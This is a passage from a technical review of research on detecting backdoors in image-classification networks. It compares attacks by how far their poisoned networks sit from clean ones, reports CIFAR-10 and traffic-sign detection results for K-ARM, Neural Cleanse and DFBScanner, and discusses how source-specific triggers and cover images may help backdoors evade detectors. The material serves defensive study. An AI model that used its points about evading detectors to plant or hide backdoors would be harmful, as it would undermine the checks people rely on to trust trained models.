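The difference in distance comes entirely from the amount of poisoned data. With 5,000 clean images in each class, β = 0.1 means 4,500 poisoned images for the source-agnostic backdoor but only 500 for the source-specific one. If the attacker spread 500 poisoned images over all nine source classes, β would be 1/90 and the distance would again be 0.0099. The theory therefore does not predict that a smaller region is harder to detect for the same number of poisoned images. It also has no term for cover images.

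### Does the distance predict detection?

Tang and colleagues tested six attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces. For every dataset they trained 200 benign networks, and for every attack on it another 200 with backdoors. They then asked six detectors to tell the backdoored networks from the benign ones. They define *detectability* as

γ = 2 |acc − 0.5|

where acc is the accuracy of the best detector. Guessing gives 0, and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with the distance expressed as α/β.

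| Attack | K-ARM accuracy | Best accuracy | Detectability | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SIG | 61.75% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Composite | 57.25% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input-aware | 80.25% | 98.25% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein | 79.50% | 86.00% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| TSA | 59.25% | 63.25% | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The correlation between detectability and α/β is 0.98 over all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, but the results fall into three clusters. Four of the attacks have values near 1, Wasserstein is near 0.7, and TSA is near 0.3. Differences between the clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relation within each cluster is weak.

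A second experiment gives better evidence because it varies the distance within one attack. The researchers trained TSA backdoors on CIFAR-10 with nine distance settings and tested them with K-ARM and SCAn. The correlation was again 0.98.

The theory offers some reasons for the relation, such as a proof that a small α limits how much the two networks' average outputs for the target label can differ on triggered images. But the proofs assume that β equals 1/κ, where κ is Pr(B) divided by Pr(A(B)). With the researchers' estimate of κ for BadNets, this assumption implies about 13 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, while these experiments used 500. For the composite attack, it implies far less than one image. The claim that α predicts detection therefore rests on the experiments.

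The experiments didn't test the effect of region size, because every backdoored network had exactly one source class. Dividing by Pr(B) also removes region size from the quantity compared with detectability. The strong correlation shows that α matters among backdoors with one source class, but it can't show whether a backdoor with nine source classes would be easier to find.

A single class is 10% of CIFAR-10 but on average only about 2% of the traffic signs, yet the best detectors did almost equally well on both datasets. Their accuracy was 100% on both for BadNets, 86.0% and 85.5% for Wasserstein, and 63.3% and 62.5% for TSA. This is weak, indirect evidence that the size of the region had little effect on detection, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

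### Why did K-ARM succeed where Neural Cleanse failed?

K-ARM's perfect result on BadNets seems to conflict with the earlier failure of Neural Cleanse, because both methods reconstruct triggers and both were tested on networks with one source class. K-ARM was also 100% accurate on the traffic sign dataset, where Neural Cleanse had found 6.5% of the targets.

The way a detector searches for triggers explains at least part of the difference. According to Tang and colleagues, K-ARM uses reinforcement learning to explore many candidate triggers of different sizes and shapes. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it can also reconstruct a trigger that moves inputs from one source class to one target class. In their experiment with two source-target pairs, K-ARM found 90% of the backdoors and Neural Cleanse found 20% in the same networks.

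Cover images probably matter too. *Demon in the Variant* used them in every source-specific network it tested. When Tang and colleagues describe their networks, they give the number of poisoned images but don't mention cover images, so they may well have used none. Without cover images, a patch trained on one class often works on many other classes too, so some of the backdoors that Tang and colleagues call source-specific may have been nearly source-agnostic.

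Results from other detectors support this explanation. In *Demon in the Variant*, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean traffic-sign classes when set to catch 95% of the targets. Tang and colleagues found the same method 98.5% accurate on traffic-sign networks with a BadNets backdoor. ABS, which looks for single neurons that a trigger strongly activates, had a false positive rate of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study but was 100% accurate on BadNets in the later one. If one source class were enough to defeat these detectors, they should have failed in both studies.

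The studies also measure success differently. *Demon in the Variant* counts how often Neural Cleanse flags the right label, whereas Tang and colleagues count how often K-ARM detects that a network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged an average of 2.3 labels per network, so counting the networks it flagged would have made it look much better, even though most of the labels it flagged were wrong.

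K-ARM's accuracy also depended on the type of trigger. When each backdoor had one source class, K-ARM was 100% accurate on BadNets patches but only 57% to 62% accurate on the composite, SIG and TSA triggers, which can affect the whole image.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train networks with the same patch and the same number of poisoned images, but vary the number of source classes and cover images. They could then run both detectors on each network and measure its off-source rate. This would show whether detection depends on the classes the attacker poisoned or on the region the trigger actually covers.

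### A detector from 2026

Yu and colleagues recently designed DFBScanner, which also looks for networks that predict the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. It examines only the weights and biases of the last layer, so it needs no images. Yu and colleagues reason that a network often has to give the target label unusual weights or an unusual bias to make the trigger work. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 measures of how unusual each label is and compares the results with those from clean networks.

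DFBScanner found 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse found 45.3% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean networks, even after the researchers adjusted its threshold. Neural Cleanse did poorly even though the backdoors were source-agnostic, because many of them had triggers other than patches.

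The benchmark includes all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors, but none confined to one source class. DFBScanner detected all 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors, which is encouraging because the effect of their trigger also depends on the source class. However, an all-to-all backdoor targets every class, so it can leave unusual weights throughout the last layer. A backdoor with one source class has only one target, and the features of its triggered images at that layer may be much like those of genuine target images.

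DFBScanner may still detect a backdoor when the features of triggered and clean images overlap. Yu and colleagues show examples of such overlap in which the target label still has unusual weights or an unusual bias. These examples don't show whether this holds when the network has been trained with cover images to respond to the trigger only on one class.
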